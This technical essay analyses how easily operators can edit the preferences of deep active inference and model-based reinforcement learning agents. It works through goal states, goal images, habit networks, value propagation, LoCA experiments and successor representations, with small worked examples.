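The reward is part of the picture. According to Champion, Grześ and colleagues (2023), in *Deconstructing deep active inference*, the released code draws it into the top three rows of pixels, on the left if it is positive and on the right if it is negative. The encoder and decoder learn to reproduce the whole picture, including these rows. To score a plan, the program predicts the resulting picture and compares its top rows with a pattern that stands for the maximum reward. (One of the agent's developers told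 Champion and colleagues that the published experiments used different code, but the original paper also mentions reward in the top pixels.)

Suppose an operator wants squares to go to the right. The pattern for the maximum reward can stay, because the agent should still maximise reward. The operator has to edit the reward function, which belongs to the environment and is easy to read. But the decoder still predicts a positive reward for a square in the bottom-left corner, so the agent keeps taking squares there. Its behaviour will change only after it has seen the new rewards and its networks have learned to predict them.

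This particular edit has a shortcut. In the version of the task that Champion and colleagues used, the reward falls below zero towards the wrong corner. If the operator replaced the maximum-reward pattern with the minimum-reward one, the agent should start taking squares to the right without retraining. But it would also take hearts and ellipses to the left, and it might learn to do nothing, because running out of time earns −1. The reward pixels carry a single number, so editing the pattern can only change which value of that number the agent prefers.

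Fountas and colleagues left the effect of changing the task's objective to future work. Millidge's agent would be even harder to edit, because it has no network that predicts rewards. As Champion and colleagues describe it, the reward appears only in the training target of a network that estimates expected free energy. After training, the agent contains no reward function and no C.

A correct new reward may also have little effect if the information term dominates. Champion and colleagues built their own agents for the shape task, and only those that maximised reward alone solved it. Those that minimised expected free energy moved down almost every time. In another experiment, they trained agents on reward alone for 200,000 iterations and then added information gain to the objective, which sharply reduced the reward the agents collected even at a weight of 1%. The researchers suspect that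 the usual formula for information gain can discourage exploration in deep agents.

### A reserved latent dimension

In *Deep Active Inference*, Ueltzhöffer (2017) gave his agent a goal through its prior expectations about its latent state. The agent controls a car in a valley. The car is too weak to drive straight up the hill, so it has to build momentum first.

As Champion and colleagues explain, the first number in the latent state is reserved for the car's position. The program overwrites the encoder's estimate of this number with the position that the car observes. It also overwrites the transition network's prediction with the target position, and gives both a small variance. The agent's model therefore predicts at every step that the car will be at the target, and the free energy includes a penalty for being anywhere else. If both variances are σ², the penalty is

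$$\frac{(x - x^*)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

where x is the observed position and x* is the target. With a variance of 0.01, being one unit away costs 50 nats and being half a unit away costs 12.5.

The target is at least as readable as an entry in C, since it is a position in the environment's own units. The operator could change this one number, but the car would drive exactly as before. The target affects only the free energy used for training. A trained policy network chooses the actions, and its input includes the car's current position but not the target. The agent doesn't compute expected free energy, so the new number has no other way to affect its choices.

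Champion and colleagues name two main drawbacks. The designer has to modify the model for each new environment because the preferences will be different. In some environments, it also isn't clear what the reserved number should represent. In Pac-Man, for example, the player has to eat all the dots while avoiding the ghosts, but an agent that sees only the screen doesn't receive the player's or the ghosts' positions.

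They also object to overwriting the encoder's output, which probably takes the agent's beliefs further from the correct posterior. They don't object to overwriting the transition network's prediction, because the designer is free to define the model that way. But the agent's prediction of the car's position then represents its goal, and an operator who read it as a forecast would be misled.

### Goal states

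Çatal, Verbelen and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Perception and Planning with Deep Active Inference*, used a similar car but stored the goal as a complete latent state of four numbers. They first trained the world model on data from random driving. Then they drove the car up the hill by hand, recorded the latent state that the encoder inferred at the end, and centred a Gaussian preference on it.

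This agent plans by simulating eight ways of driving for the next 90 steps, with left or right throttle for each block of 30, and comparing the predicted states with the goal. An edit to the goal can therefore take effect at the next plan. To make one, the operator drives the car to a different place and replaces the four numbers with the new ones.

Those numbers would be hard to write by hand, because nothing about (0.3, −1.2, 0.8, 0.1) suggests the top of a hill. The operator can pass them through the decoder to see which position they represent. But the car observes only its position, so the decoder won't show its speed, even though the latent state must contain some information about speed for the model to predict well. If the car was still moving quickly when the demonstration ended, the operator may have given the car a preference for speed without noticing.

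A new goal can also change how cautious the agent is. The agent's score combines the distance from the goal with the uncertainty of its predictions. The distance is squared, so a goal twice as far away in latent space has four times the penalty. Çatal and colleagues gave uncertainty ten times its normal weight to make the car choose the careful route, which starts by moving away from the hill. The operator might need to change this weight after editing the goal.

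### What happens when the encoder changes

The four numbers represent the top of the hill only under the encoder that produced them. Training improves how well the networks reconstruct and predict observations, but it doesn't determine which latent number represents position. As *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* notes, there is no way to ensure that the learned states match those of the outside world.

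Let T swap two of the latent numbers. If the encoder applies T to its output, and the decoder and transition network change to match, every predicted observation stays the same, so training doesn't favour either arrangement. But the top of the hill, which was encoded as s*, is now encoded as T(s*), while the stored goal is still s*.

Suppose a latent state has two numbers, position and velocity, and the goal is (1, 0), which means being at rest on the hilltop. The builders then retrain the networks from a new random starting point, and the encoder puts velocity first. The same goal now means driving through the bottom of the valley at speed. The goal still has the right number of entries, so the program raises no error and the agent plans how to reach it.

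Smaller changes cause smaller errors. If further training stretches the scale so that the hilltop is at 1.5 instead of 1, an agent with the old goal will stop two thirds of the way to the top.

The operator can prevent this by keeping the demonstration and encoding it again whenever the encoder changes. For this car, the operator needs the whole sequence rather than just the final observation, because the encoder also uses the previous latent state and the last action.

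### Goal images

*Contrastive Active Inference* (Mazzaglia, Verbelen and Dhoedt, 2021) stores the goal as an image, which the program can encode again after any change to the networks. In a grid task, the image shows the agent on a green square. Anyone can see what the image represents, and an operator can replace it with another.

It is hard to measure how well a predicted situation matches the goal image. The researchers tried comparing images pixel by pixel in a task where a robot arm had to reach a particular position. Most of each image was background, so an arm in a completely different pose scored 0.98, against 1.00 for the goal itself. Agents trained with this comparison failed in every run. Replacing the goal image in such an agent would hardly change its scores.

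Their own method learns the comparison. One network, h, processes images, another, g, processes latent states, and the program multiplies their outputs:

$$f(o, s) = h(o)^{\mathsf T} g(s)$$

Training raises this value for matching pairs of images and states and lowers it for mismatched pairs. The agent then seeks states that match the goal image better than they match other images. On most of the tasks, it performed about as well as reinforcement learning agents with access to the reward.

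How the agent interprets a goal image depends on the features its networks have learned. In the grid task, the agent gave high scores to all the corners, although only one was green. In a version of the arm task with video playing in the background, it reached the right pose even though the goal image had a plain blue background. Ignoring the background is usually an advantage. But if the networks have also learned to ignore a warning light, a new goal image that shows the same pose with the light off instead of on will have no effect.

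Mazzaglia and colleagues warn that an agent that has never seen the desired outcome may settle for the most similar state it knows. If an operator gave the delivery robot a picture of a fourth-floor desk it had never visited, the robot might take parcels to a similar desk on the third floor.

Their agent has no decoder, so the operator can't turn its predicted states into pictures to see what it is planning. The operator could instead test the new goal by measuring how well it matches the states the agent infers from familiar images. If an image of the third-floor desk scores as well as one of the fourth-floor desk, the goal image isn't specific enough. Even with a good goal image, the operator would have to retrain the networks that choose actions and estimate long-run scores, because they were trained for the old goal.

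### Preferences learned from experts

Showing an agent what to do can be easier than describing it. In *Bayesian Policy Selection Using Active Inference*, Çatal, Nauta and colleagues (2019) drove the car up the hill five times from different starting points and turned these runs into a preferred distribution over latent states at each step. This distribution was broad at the beginning, where the runs differed, and narrow at the end, where they all reached the top.

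An operator edits these preferences by recording new runs, and probably has to discard the old ones. Suppose five runs end at position 1 and the operator adds five that end at −1. If the program fits a single Gaussian to all ten, the mean is 0, so the agent most prefers position 0, where no expert run ended.

Designers can also train a network to score states by how well they fit the expert's behaviour. Shin and colleagues use the term "prior preference learning" for learning preferences from experts. A small network with eight inputs and one layer of 64 hidden units has 641 weights and biases. None of them stands for a single outcome, and changing one can shift the scores of many states. The operator can compute the score of any state, but can't print a list of what the agent prefers.

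The demonstrations may also leave the preference ambiguous. Suppose an expert always delivers parcels to the desk while the lights are on. The network could fit these runs by giving a high score to the delivered parcel, to the lights, or to both. An operator who wanted the robot to stop using the desk might find that it had been seeking the lights. To tell the two apart, the operator would need runs in which the expert delivers in the dark.

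| Form of the preference | What the operator edits | Can a person read it? | What needs retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | The reward function | Yes | The networks that predict reward, or those trained on it |
| Reserved latent dimension | The target value | Yes, in the environment's units | The policy network |
| Goal state | The latent numbers, using a new demonstration | Only with the decoder's help | Nothing, if the agent plans afresh |
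| Goal image | The image | Yes, but not the features used to match it | The action and utility networks |
| Distribution fitted to expert runs | The set of runs | Only by looking at the runs | The distribution, and any policy network trained on it |
| Preference network | The runs, and through them the weights | Only one score at a time | The preference network, and any policy network trained on it |

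The table follows from how the agents work, and none of these papers measured how well an edit succeeds. Torresan and colleagues compared preferences over states in a small grid, but left the comparison with preferences over observations and rewards for future work.

### When predictions and preferences share weights

In a discrete agent, A and C both affect behaviour, but they are separate arrays, and editing one leaves the other unchanged. In a deep agent, predictions and preferences are entangled if they depend on some of the same weights, so that changing those weights to alter one also alters the other. (Fountas and colleagues describe their agent's latent states as "disentangled", but they mean that the latent numbers vary independently of one another.)

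A network with three weights is enough to show the effect. It computes a hidden value wx from an input x, then multiplies this value by a to predict the car's position and by b to get a preference score. Suppose x, w and a are all 1 and b is 2. The predicted position is 1 and the score is 2.

An operator wants the score to be −2. In a network this small, they could set b to −2 and leave the prediction alone. In a large network they would normally have to train it on the new score, which changes every weight that contributed to the old one. One step of gradient descent on half the squared error, with a learning rate of 0.1, gives

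$$b = 2 - 0.1 \times 4 \times 1 = 1.6 \qquad w = 1 - 0.1 \times 4 \times 2 = 0.2$$

The score falls from 2 to 0.32, as the operator intended. But the predicted position also falls, from 1 to 0.2, although nothing in the world has changed. Entanglement also means that learning can change the score. If the agent had instead learned from new observations that w should be 1.5, its score would have risen to 3 without anyone editing its preferences.

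Training on observations at the same time would push w back towards a value that predicts well. The operator could also freeze w and train only b, provided the hidden value contains the information the new preference depends on.

Fountas and colleagues' agent is entangled in this sense because the same decoder draws both the shape and the reward. The overlap may be limited, since one of the agent's ten latent variables appears to control the reward pixels and another the shape.

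The operator can replace a stored goal state without affecting the encoder, but retraining the encoder changes what the goal state means. The same is true of a separate preference network that takes latent states as input. The operator can change a goal image freely, but if they want the warning light to count, they have to retrain h and g, which also shape how the agent infers its state.

Champion and colleagues offer some evidence on how much of a network depends on its objective. They compared an agent that maximised reward with one that minimised expected free energy. Both always took the action they scored best. They learned very similar representations, except in the last layer of the network that scores actions and in the layers that estimate uncertainty. An operator might therefore be able to keep most of a network after editing the agent's preferences. But these two agents had the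 same rewards and differed in whether they valued information, so a change of preference could affect more of the network.

The uncertainty layers differed for another reason. The agent that minimised expected free energy nearly always moved down, so it became confident only about the effects of moving down. Discrete agents develop the same kind of gap, so shared weights aren't needed to explain it.

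Newer robots can have more networks for an edit to pass through. *Real-World Robot Control by Deep Active Inference* (2025) describes a robot whose world model learns from data that people collected. To reduce the computation needed for planning, a second, abstract world model learns how the first model's states relate to a set of abstract actions. If the builders retrained the first model to cover a new goal, they would probably have to retrain the abstract one too, because the states it works with would no longer mean the same thing.

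## What trained policy and value networks retain after an edit

A deep agent whose habit network chooses its actions will keep acting as before after an edit to its preferences, even if it has a good world model. The maze agent did this after the swap of cheese and shock.

Suppose the builders of the left/right agent train a network to copy its planner while C = (2, 0) and γ = 1, using softmax(−γG) as the target and the agent's state as the only input. When the operator changes C to (0, 2), the planner's probability of going left falls from 0.83 to 0.17, but the network's stays at 0.83. A larger edit, such as C = (0, 2000), would overwhelm almost any habit stored in E, but it wouldn't change the network's output because C isn't an input to the network.

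The operator can't easily subtract the old preferences from the network's output either. The operator can recover left's 1.6-nat lead from its probability of 0.83, but not how much of that lead came from C and how much from information gain. To correct the output, the operator would have to multiply each action's probability by $e^{-\gamma(G_{\text{new}} - G_{\text{old}})}$ and renormalise. This requires computing the expected free energies, which the network was meant to make unnecessary.

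More training fixes the network if the targets come from a planner that uses the new C. If the network stored only the log odds of left against right and learned by gradient descent at a rate of 0.1, it would come to favor right over left after about 30 updates. But training corrects the network only for situations that come up in training, and an agent that follows its old habits keeps returning to the same situations.

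### How a new preference spreads through a value network

In Millidge's agent, the network that estimates long-run expected free energy learns from its own later estimates. The target for one step is the score of that step plus whatever the network currently predicts for the next one. With signs reversed so that higher is better, and no information to gain, the update for an agent that expects to choose well from then on is

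$$W(s,a) \leftarrow C(o') + \max_{a'} W(s',a')$$

where o′ and s′ are the outcome and the state that the action leads to. An edit to C therefore has to wait for more training, and each update carries the change back by just one step.

Suppose an agent starts on square 1 of a five-square corridor. It can only move forwards, except that on square 1 it can leave by a door, which scores 1. Reaching square 5 ends the run and scores 2. The operator then lowers the score of square 5 to −2, so the agent should now take the door. In each sweep, the program updates all four stored values at once, using the values from the previous sweep.

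| Sweeps since the edit | Value of moving on from square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 | Square 4 | Choice at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | Move on |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | −2 | Move on |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | −2 | −2 | Move on |
| 3 | 2 | −2 | −2 | −2 | Move on |
| 4 | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 | Door |

Four sweeps of a table this small take no time at all. If the agent updates only the square it is standing on, however, each walk along the corridor corrects just one more value, so the agent reaches the square it now dislikes four times before it first takes the door. Networks also learn gradually. If each update moves a value only a tenth of the way to its target, the agent needs 26 sweeps. (Updating from square 4 backwards, with full-sized steps, would take a single sweep.)

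The delay can be much longer if the agent can turn back. After the first sweep, the value of moving on from square 4 is −2, but the value of going back to square 3 is still 2, because moving from square 3 to square 4 is still valued at 2. Each of these two values is computed from the other, so neither ever falls, and the agent moves up and down the corridor seeking a score that no longer exists. Many agents discount later scores, which makes the false values decay. The agent takes the door after six sweeps with a discount factor of 0.9 per step, and after 68 sweeps with a factor of 0.99.

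Raising a score doesn't cause this problem, since a higher value replaces a lower one as soon as it arrives. So an edit that removes a preference may take much longer to spread than one that adds a preference, and operators will often need to remove preferences.

### Tree search with an old habit network

Fountas and colleagues' agent has a habit network but also plans, so an edit to its preferences can change its behaviour without retraining. How much the behaviour changes depends on how long the agent searches.

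1. It simulates a possible future, three steps deep. In a state that the search hasn't visited before, it samples the action from the habit network. In a state it has visited, it samples from a softmax of the selection scores given below.
2. It predicts what the agent would observe and computes the expected free energy. The preferences enter the search here.
3. It passes the result back to the earlier states in the tree and starts again, up to a maximum of 300 loops in the shape-sorting task or 100 in Animal-AI, a three-dimensional environment with objects to seek and avoid.
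4. It stops early if one action has received a clear majority of the visits.
5. It samples the real action in proportion to the visits, and trains the habit network to reproduce whatever action the agent took.

The selection score of action a in state s is

$$U(s,a) = -\tilde G(s,a) + c\,\frac{h(a\mid s)}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

Here $\tilde G$ is the current estimate of expected free energy, h is the habit network's probability for the action, N is the number of times the search has tried the action, and c is a constant set to 1. (The paper omits the minus sign from the first term, which makes sense only if $\tilde G$ already stands for the negative.) The habit term shrinks each time the search tries the action, but the preference term doesn't.

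Suppose the habit network gives left a probability of 0.95 and right 0.05, and the operator has changed C to (0, 2), so left scores 0.2 and right 1.8. Assume that one simulation reveals an action's exact score and that untried actions start at zero. The first simulation almost always goes left. Left's selection score is then 0.2 + 0.95/2 = 0.675, against 0.05 for right, so the second simulation goes right with probability 0.35. Once the search has tried right, right's selection score rises to 1.825, and most later simulations also go right.

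| Simulations before acting | Probability that the agent goes right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.21 |
| 6 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 0.80 |
| 300 | 0.82 |

With a single simulation, the agent takes the action the habit network proposes. A planner without habits would go right with probability 0.83, so with 300 simulations the agent comes very close to passing the replanning test. A habit of the same strength in E would never weaken with more simulations, and would keep the agent going left 79% of the time.

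Builders have a reason to keep searches short, because the full search is slow. Producing the learning curves for the shape task took about four days per agent with the full search, compared with ten hours for simpler ways of choosing actions. In Animal-AI, Fountas and colleagues got their best results with just 16 loops, but they measured performance on the goal the agent had trained for, where a good habit network makes a long search unnecessary. The best budget for an agent whose preferences have just changed could be much higher.

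A new goal several moves away is harder to find. If reaching it takes three unfamiliar moves in a row, and the habit network gives each a 5% probability, a simulation through new states will find it once in 8,000 attempts on average. Later simulations do better because the second visit to a state uses the selection scores. When neither move has shown any benefit, these scores raise the chance of the unfamiliar move to about 40%. But the search has to return to each state along the way, and 16 loops may not be enough for that.

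How the operator writes the edit also affects this search. C = (−2, 0) expresses the same preference as C = (0, 2), but left now scores −1.8, below the zero assigned to untried actions, so the second simulation goes right with probability 0.80 instead of 0.35. If a program starts untried actions at zero, penalising the old outcome moves the search away from the old habit faster than rewarding the new one.

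Early stopping can end the search before it has tried the new action. The search stops when the leading action's share of the visits exceeds an even share by more than a threshold. In the shape task the threshold was 0.8, but with four actions the excess can't be more than 0.75, so the rule as written never applies. In Animal-AI the best threshold was about 0.1, so the search stops once one of the three actions has more than 43% of the visits. Read literally, this would end every search after one loop, because the one action tried, chosen by the habit network, would have all the visits. The program may well prevent this, for instance by requiring a minimum number of loops. In the left/right example, even a minimum of five loops would leave a 13% chance that the search had tried only left.

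### Whether the habit network corrects itself

Because the habit network learns from the agent's actions, a long enough search gradually corrects it. With 300 simulations, the agent goes right 82% of the time, so the network learns to propose going right, and later searches find the new goal sooner. With only one simulation, the network trains on its own proposals. It proposed going left 95% of the time before the edit, so the agent still goes left 95% of the time, and the resulting training data match the network's old proposals instead of correcting them.

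The Animal-AI agent's habits may have come from its training data rather than its preferences. To save computing time, Fountas and colleagues trained it on data generated by a simple rule of moving towards the greenest pixels. A habit network trained to copy those actions would presumably keep steering the agent towards green after an operator edited the preferences to favour another colour.

An edit can also disturb the world model. While the agent learns, the program compares the habit network's probabilities with the planner's and gives the transition network's predictions a lower precision when the two differ. In Animal-AI the precision ranges from 5 to 7. An edit that made the planner and the habit network differ could therefore lower it from near 7 to near 5, which would increase the variance of the predicted states by about 40%, even though the edit had nothing to do with how the world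 works. An operator could also use this comparison, because a large difference after an edit shows where the habit network is out of date.

The operator could also retrain the whole agent under the new preferences. That took about 26 hours on one graphics card for the shape task, and eight days for Animal-AI when the agent learned from its own actions.

### Evidence from reinforcement learning

The figures above are predictions, because Fountas and colleagues did not test changed objectives. The closest measurements come from reinforcement learning agents that learn a world model. In *The LoCA Regret* (2020), Van Seijen and colleagues introduced a test for these agents, Local Change Adaptation (LoCA), based on the experiments neuroscientists use to distinguish planning from habit in rodents and people.

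In a LoCA environment, an agent can finish at either of two places, T1 or T2. At first the reward is 4 at T1 and 2 at T2, and the agent learns to head for T1 from almost anywhere. Then the reward at T1 drops to 1. After that, the agent starts every episode in a small zone around T1 that it can't leave, so it experiences the new reward without revisiting the rest of the environment. An agent that plans with its model should be able to infer that T2 is now the better goal from everywhere outside the zone.

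Van Seijen and colleagues tested MuZero, a planning agent with record results on Atari games, on a simple task of driving a car up a hill. MuZero adapted much better than Sarsa(λ), a standard method that learns action values without a world model, but much worse than a true planner would.

Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, simplified the test and looked for the causes of failure. They started with three small grid-world agents that learned the original task equally well. The first updated the value of a randomly chosen state at each step, and it switched to T2. The second was identical except that it updated only its current state, and it never switched. The third updated random states but used a model that predicted two steps ahead, and it didn't switch either. Its predictions depended on what the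 agent usually did at the second step, so they still reflected the old policy.

The two agents that failed did worse than Sarsa(λ), which kept going to T1 and collecting its reward of 1. They mostly moved back and forth and collected nothing, much like the agent in the two-way corridor. A partly updated agent can therefore earn less under the new rewards than one that ignores the change completely.

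Wan and colleagues then tested PlaNet and DreamerV2, which learn from images, on a robot arm with two targets, and neither adapted. When the agents kept their past experience, the old data led them to overestimate the reward at T1. When the researchers cleared that data at the change, DreamerV2 learned the right reward for T1 but forgot the rewards everywhere else. PlaNet has no policy or value network, so its failure must have come from what it had learned about the world and the rewards.

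These experiments differ from an operator's edit because the agents had to discover the new reward from experience, and nobody told them that it had changed. An operator supplies the new preferences directly. If PlaNet had received a correct new reward function in place of its learned one, it should have changed its behaviour at the next plan, because it plans afresh each time. DreamerV2 would still have needed to retrain its policy and value networks.

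| Cause of failure in the LoCA tests | Does it affect an operator's edit? |
|---|---|
| Value updates only where the agent currently is | Yes |
| A world model that assumes the old policy | Yes |
| Old rewards in the stored experience | Only if the program reuses the old scores |
| Forgetting places the agent no longer visits | Less, since the agent can keep training on its old experience |

The third row depends on what the agent has stored. If it has stored its past observations, the program can rescore them with the new preferences and train on the result. If it has stored only the scores, every training batch trains the networks on the old preferences again.

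The second row might apply to Fountas and colleagues' agent, whose transition network predicts five time steps at once in the shape task. If the agent repeats the same action for all five steps, the prediction doesn't depend on its policy. But if it chooses a new action at each step, the network has learned what happens when the agent takes one action and then follows its old policy.

Wan and colleagues did find a method that adapted. They modified Dyna, an older algorithm that trains a value function on simulated steps, to start those steps from recently visited states that it had stored. On the hill-climbing task, it reached nearly the best possible return after the change, even when the car's movements were quite random. This version used a linear model in which learning about one state affects few others. A version with neural networks failed because its learned rewards were wrong. An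 operator who supplied the rewards would avoid that particular problem, so it seems sensible to run value updates from a wide range of stored states after an edit, before letting the agent act.

Later work on LoCA has concentrated on learning the new reward. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) proposes a store of experience that forgets locally, so the agent can discard outdated rewards near T1 and keep what it knows about other places. *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) makes the test harder by adding noise to the rewards and, in one version, changing the transitions. An operator who specifies the new score directly would avoid the problem of noisy rewards but would still have to deal with changed transitions.

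### Turning plans into habits

An agent with a fixed policy network can still pursue a new goal if the goal can influence one of the network's inputs. In *Habits and goals in synergy*, a small robot learned over 400,000 steps to escape from a T-shaped maze by either of two exits. Its policy network takes as input an "intention" made up of two numbers. When the robot acts from habit, the program draws the intention at random, and the robot leaves by one exit or the other. When the robot has a goal, the program keeps all the weights fixed and searches for an intention whose predicted results match the goal.

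The researchers gave 32 trained robots five goals they had not been trained on, such as reaching the place shown in a picture or avoiding the sight of a colour. The robots succeeded in 97.4% to 100% of trials. Changing the goal is very similar to an operator's edit, so this is good evidence that an edit can work immediately in an agent with a trained policy network. But the robots' habits already covered nearly everything the goals required, and according to the paper, a robot may be unable to reach a goal outside them. An operator who wanted it to stay at the bottom of the maze might find that no intention produces that behaviour.

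The same paper shows how to lose this flexibility. After one robot had planned its way to the top-right exit ten times, the researchers trained a small network to output the resulting intentions directly. The robot then took that exit in all 30 of the trials they plotted. The network receives the robot's internal state but not the goal, so if an operator replaced the goal with the left-hand exit, the robot would still go right whenever it relied on the network. The operator could correct this by discarding the network, because the original planner is intact.

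If builders also used the learned intentions as the starting point for later planning, a new goal would have to outweigh the old habit even while the robot was planning. The original method penalises intentions that are far from the usual ones, and the penalty for a shift of one unit is 0.5 nats. The learned intentions vary much less, with a variance of 0.1, so the penalty for the same shift away from them would be 5 nats.

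Hashash, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference as the Test-Time Scaling Law for Physical AI Agents*, propose making this conversion of plans into habits a permanent part of how robots and vehicles learn. (Friston is a co-author.) Their agent normally follows a trained base policy, $\pi_0$. It plans only when its observations are surprising enough, and planning adjusts the base policy instead of replacing it:

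$$\pi'(a\mid s) \propto \pi_0(a\mid s)\; e^{-\gamma\,\theta\,S(a)}$$

S(a) is the surprise the agent expects from action a. The program approximates it with expected free energy, which depends on the agent's preferences. The factor θ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how surprising the present situation is.

In the paper's simulation, a car had learned that pedestrians cross only when its light is red, and then met a pedestrian crossing while its light was green. The method avoided a collision in every test, while the base policy alone avoided one in 3% of tests. The car also did 36% less planning than one that planned at every step.

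After an edit to the preferences, the street would still match the car's predictions, so the surprise would stay below the threshold and the car would follow its base policy without using the new preferences. Even in a surprising situation, the edit would have little influence. θ reached 0.29 when the pedestrian appeared, and γ was 0.5, so the formula multiplies the new action's advantage by 0.145. If the base policy gives the old action 95% and the new one 5%, an advantage of 1.6 nats lowers the old action's probability only to 94%. The new action would need an advantage of about 20 nats to become as likely as the old one.

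The car then updates its base policy from what it has planned, using counts like those used to learn E, but with a separate set for each state. Over 50 encounters with a pedestrian crossing on green, the base policy's probability of slowing down rose from 0.3 to 0.92. The surprise fell from 1.95 bits to about 0.2 because the world model had learned to assign the pedestrian a higher probability, so the car had less and less need to plan.

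Hashash and colleagues didn't change the car's preferences afterwards. Suppose an operator finds that the car brakes too early and causes collisions from behind, and edits its preferences to favor holding its speed for one more step. Before the 50 encounters, the pedestrian would have made the car plan. Now the car expects the pedestrian, so it skips planning and brakes early 92% of the time. If each encounter added one count, the car would have to hold its speed nearly 50 more times before the probability of braking early fell below half, and the base policy would rarely select that action. After the edit, the operator would need to force the car to plan, with θ at 1 and a higher γ, and reset the counts built up under the old preferences.

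## Designs that keep preferences separate from trained networks

Editing an agent's preferences (C) doesn't affect a policy network trained under the old ones, because C isn't one of the network's inputs. Builders who expect to correct an agent later can choose which parts to train and where the preferences enter the computation so that later edits take effect.

### Training only the encoder

Agents that see images or other continuous data need a network, but the network doesn't have to choose the actions. Version 1.0.0 of pymdp made its agent's methods differentiable, so a builder can train a neural network that feeds observations to an otherwise discrete agent. In pymdp's example, *Training a neural network to transform continuous into discrete observations*, the agent occupies one of five states in a line and can step back, stay or step forward. It observes its state only as a point on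 a plane, scattered around that state's centre. An encoder with about 134,000 weights and biases turns each point into probabilities for five categories. A, B, C and D stay fixed, and C gives the last state a score of 8 and the others 0.

The encoder learns to produce categories that agree with A and with the moves B predicts. This objective doesn't include C, and the training data come from random actions, so training under any other C would have produced the same encoder. An edit to C therefore takes one line and passes both the replanning test and the retraining test.

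The operator now depends on the encoder's labels. After training, these were correct about 95% of the time, up from 58%. But the tutorial calculates both figures after trying all 120 ways of matching the five categories to the five states and keeping the best. If the encoder had swapped two labels, it would still score 95%, and an edit favouring one of those states would send the agent to the other. Training discourages this because the swapped labels wouldn't fit the moves in B. The program also calculates the accuracy without this matching but doesn't print it, and an operator should check that figure before editing C.

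In the tutorial's test run, the agent stepped forward eight times and reached the last state on the fourth step. Stepping forward is the best move in every state, so the run is a weak test of the encoder. If the operator moved the score of 8 to the middle state, the agent would have to infer which side of the middle it was on.

The builder could easily lose this separation by training the encoder on how well the agent's actions satisfy C, since gradients can also pass through the planning code. This training would not teach the encoder to distinguish the five states, because the same move is best in all of them, and the edit to the middle state would then fail.

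### Planning every decision afresh

An agent can also learn its world model with networks and plan every decision from scratch, as Çatal and colleagues' car does. An edit to its preferences takes effect at the next decision and passes the replanning test. The drawback is that the agent has to compute a plan at every step, even if nobody ever edits its preferences.

Millidge and Buckley (2022), in *Successor Representation Active Inference*, estimate that the cost of exhaustive planning grows as

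$$n_s\, T^2\, n_a^{\,T}$$

with $n_s$ states, $n_a$ actions and a horizon of T steps. To keep run times manageable, they limited a standard pymdp agent to seven steps, and it couldn't solve the larger grids.

A short horizon also limits which edits work. If the operator moves the goal to a square nine steps away and C scores only that square, no seven-step plan reaches it. Every plan then has the same score, and the agent has no reason to move toward the goal. Raising the square's score doesn't help. The agent still passes the replanning test, because a fresh planner with the same horizon would do no better. The operator could lengthen the horizon, score some squares along the way, or mark the goal in H and use inductive planning.

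### Giving the network the preferences as an input

A policy network can respond to an edit if C is one of its inputs and the builders train it under many different preferences. Such a network acts quickly and needs no retraining after an edit, but it responds reliably only to preferences similar to those used in training.

A network with two weights shows how this can go wrong. It computes the log odds of going left for the left/right agent:

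$$\ln\frac{q(\text{left})}{q(\text{right})} = w_1 C_1 + w_2 C_2$$

At γ = 1, the correct weights are 0.8 and −0.8. Suppose the builders train the network only on preferences of the form (c, 0), with c between −2 and 2. The first weight settles at 0.8. The gradient for the second weight is proportional to $C_2$, which is always zero, so that weight keeps its random starting value, say 0.3.

If the operator writes the new preference as (−2, 0), the log odds of going left are −1.6 and the agent goes left with probability 0.17, as intended. Writing the same preference as (0, 2) gives log odds of +0.6 and a probability of 0.65. An agent with no preferences would go left half the time, so the second version moves the agent away from the outcome the edit was meant to favour.

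Subtracting the average from C before passing it to the network would fix this case, since both versions would become (−1, 1). It wouldn't help with an outcome that the training preferences never scored. If the delivery robot trained on every floor of the building but never with a penalty for spills, an operator who adds that penalty later is relying on weights that training never adjusted. Builders can't train on every version of C either, since ten outcomes with five possible scores each give nearly ten million versions.

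The small robot in *Habits and goals in synergy* reached unfamiliar goals by searching for a suitable intention, which is closer to planning than to a single pass through a network. Its success is therefore only weak evidence that a network can respond correctly to an unfamiliar C in one pass.

### Storing expected visits instead of values

A value network combines two kinds of knowledge: where the agent is likely to go and how much it likes what is there. A successor representation stores only the first. It is a matrix M with an entry for each pair of states, giving the number of visits the agent can expect to make to the second state if it starts from the first. Later visits count for less. The value of each state is then a matrix product:

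$$V = M c, \qquad M = (I - \lambda T)^{-1}$$

Here c lists the score of each state under C, T gives the probability of moving between each pair of states under a default policy, I is the identity matrix, and λ is the discount per step. After an edit, the program recalculates c and repeats the multiplication. At each step, the agent moves to the reachable state with the highest value.

Millidge and Buckley built an active inference agent on this principle. The agent's scores include information gain as well as preferences. When they made some squares of a grid "unknowable" by changing A, the agent could recalculate every value without changing M.

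M depends on the default policy, which the old preferences may have shaped, even though M doesn't contain C. Suppose an agent starts in a hall, where it can leave by a door, which scores 1, or walk to a fork. From the fork it can enter the left or right room, and either choice ends the run. The left room scores 2 and the right room 0, so the agent has always gone left. The operator now swaps these two scores. With a discount of 0.9, the value of walking to the fork depends on which policy M describes.

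| Policy at the fork | Expected visits to the right room | Value of the fork after the edit | Choice in the hall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 0 | 0 | Door |
| Left or right at random | 0.45 | 0.9 | Door |
| Always right | 0.9 | 1.8 | Fork |

If M describes the old policy, no score for the right room can attract the agent from the hall, because M multiplies that score by zero. If M describes a random policy, the room's score gets some weight, but the agent still undervalues the fork because M reflects a wrong turn there half the time. The operator would have to raise the room's score above 2.2 before the agent left the door alone.

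An operator who tested the edit only at the fork would miss all this. At the fork, the agent compares the two rooms directly, and M, as defined above, includes the current visit, so the agent turns right.

An agent that still has B can recover without new experience. The program finds the best action in each state under the current values, recalculates M for that policy, and repeats. In this example, one round is enough, because the improved policy turns right at the fork and the fork's value rises to 1.8. Each round may require inverting a matrix, which takes computation that grows with the cube of the number of states. An agent that learned M directly from its own visits and has no B would have to explore the right-hand side.

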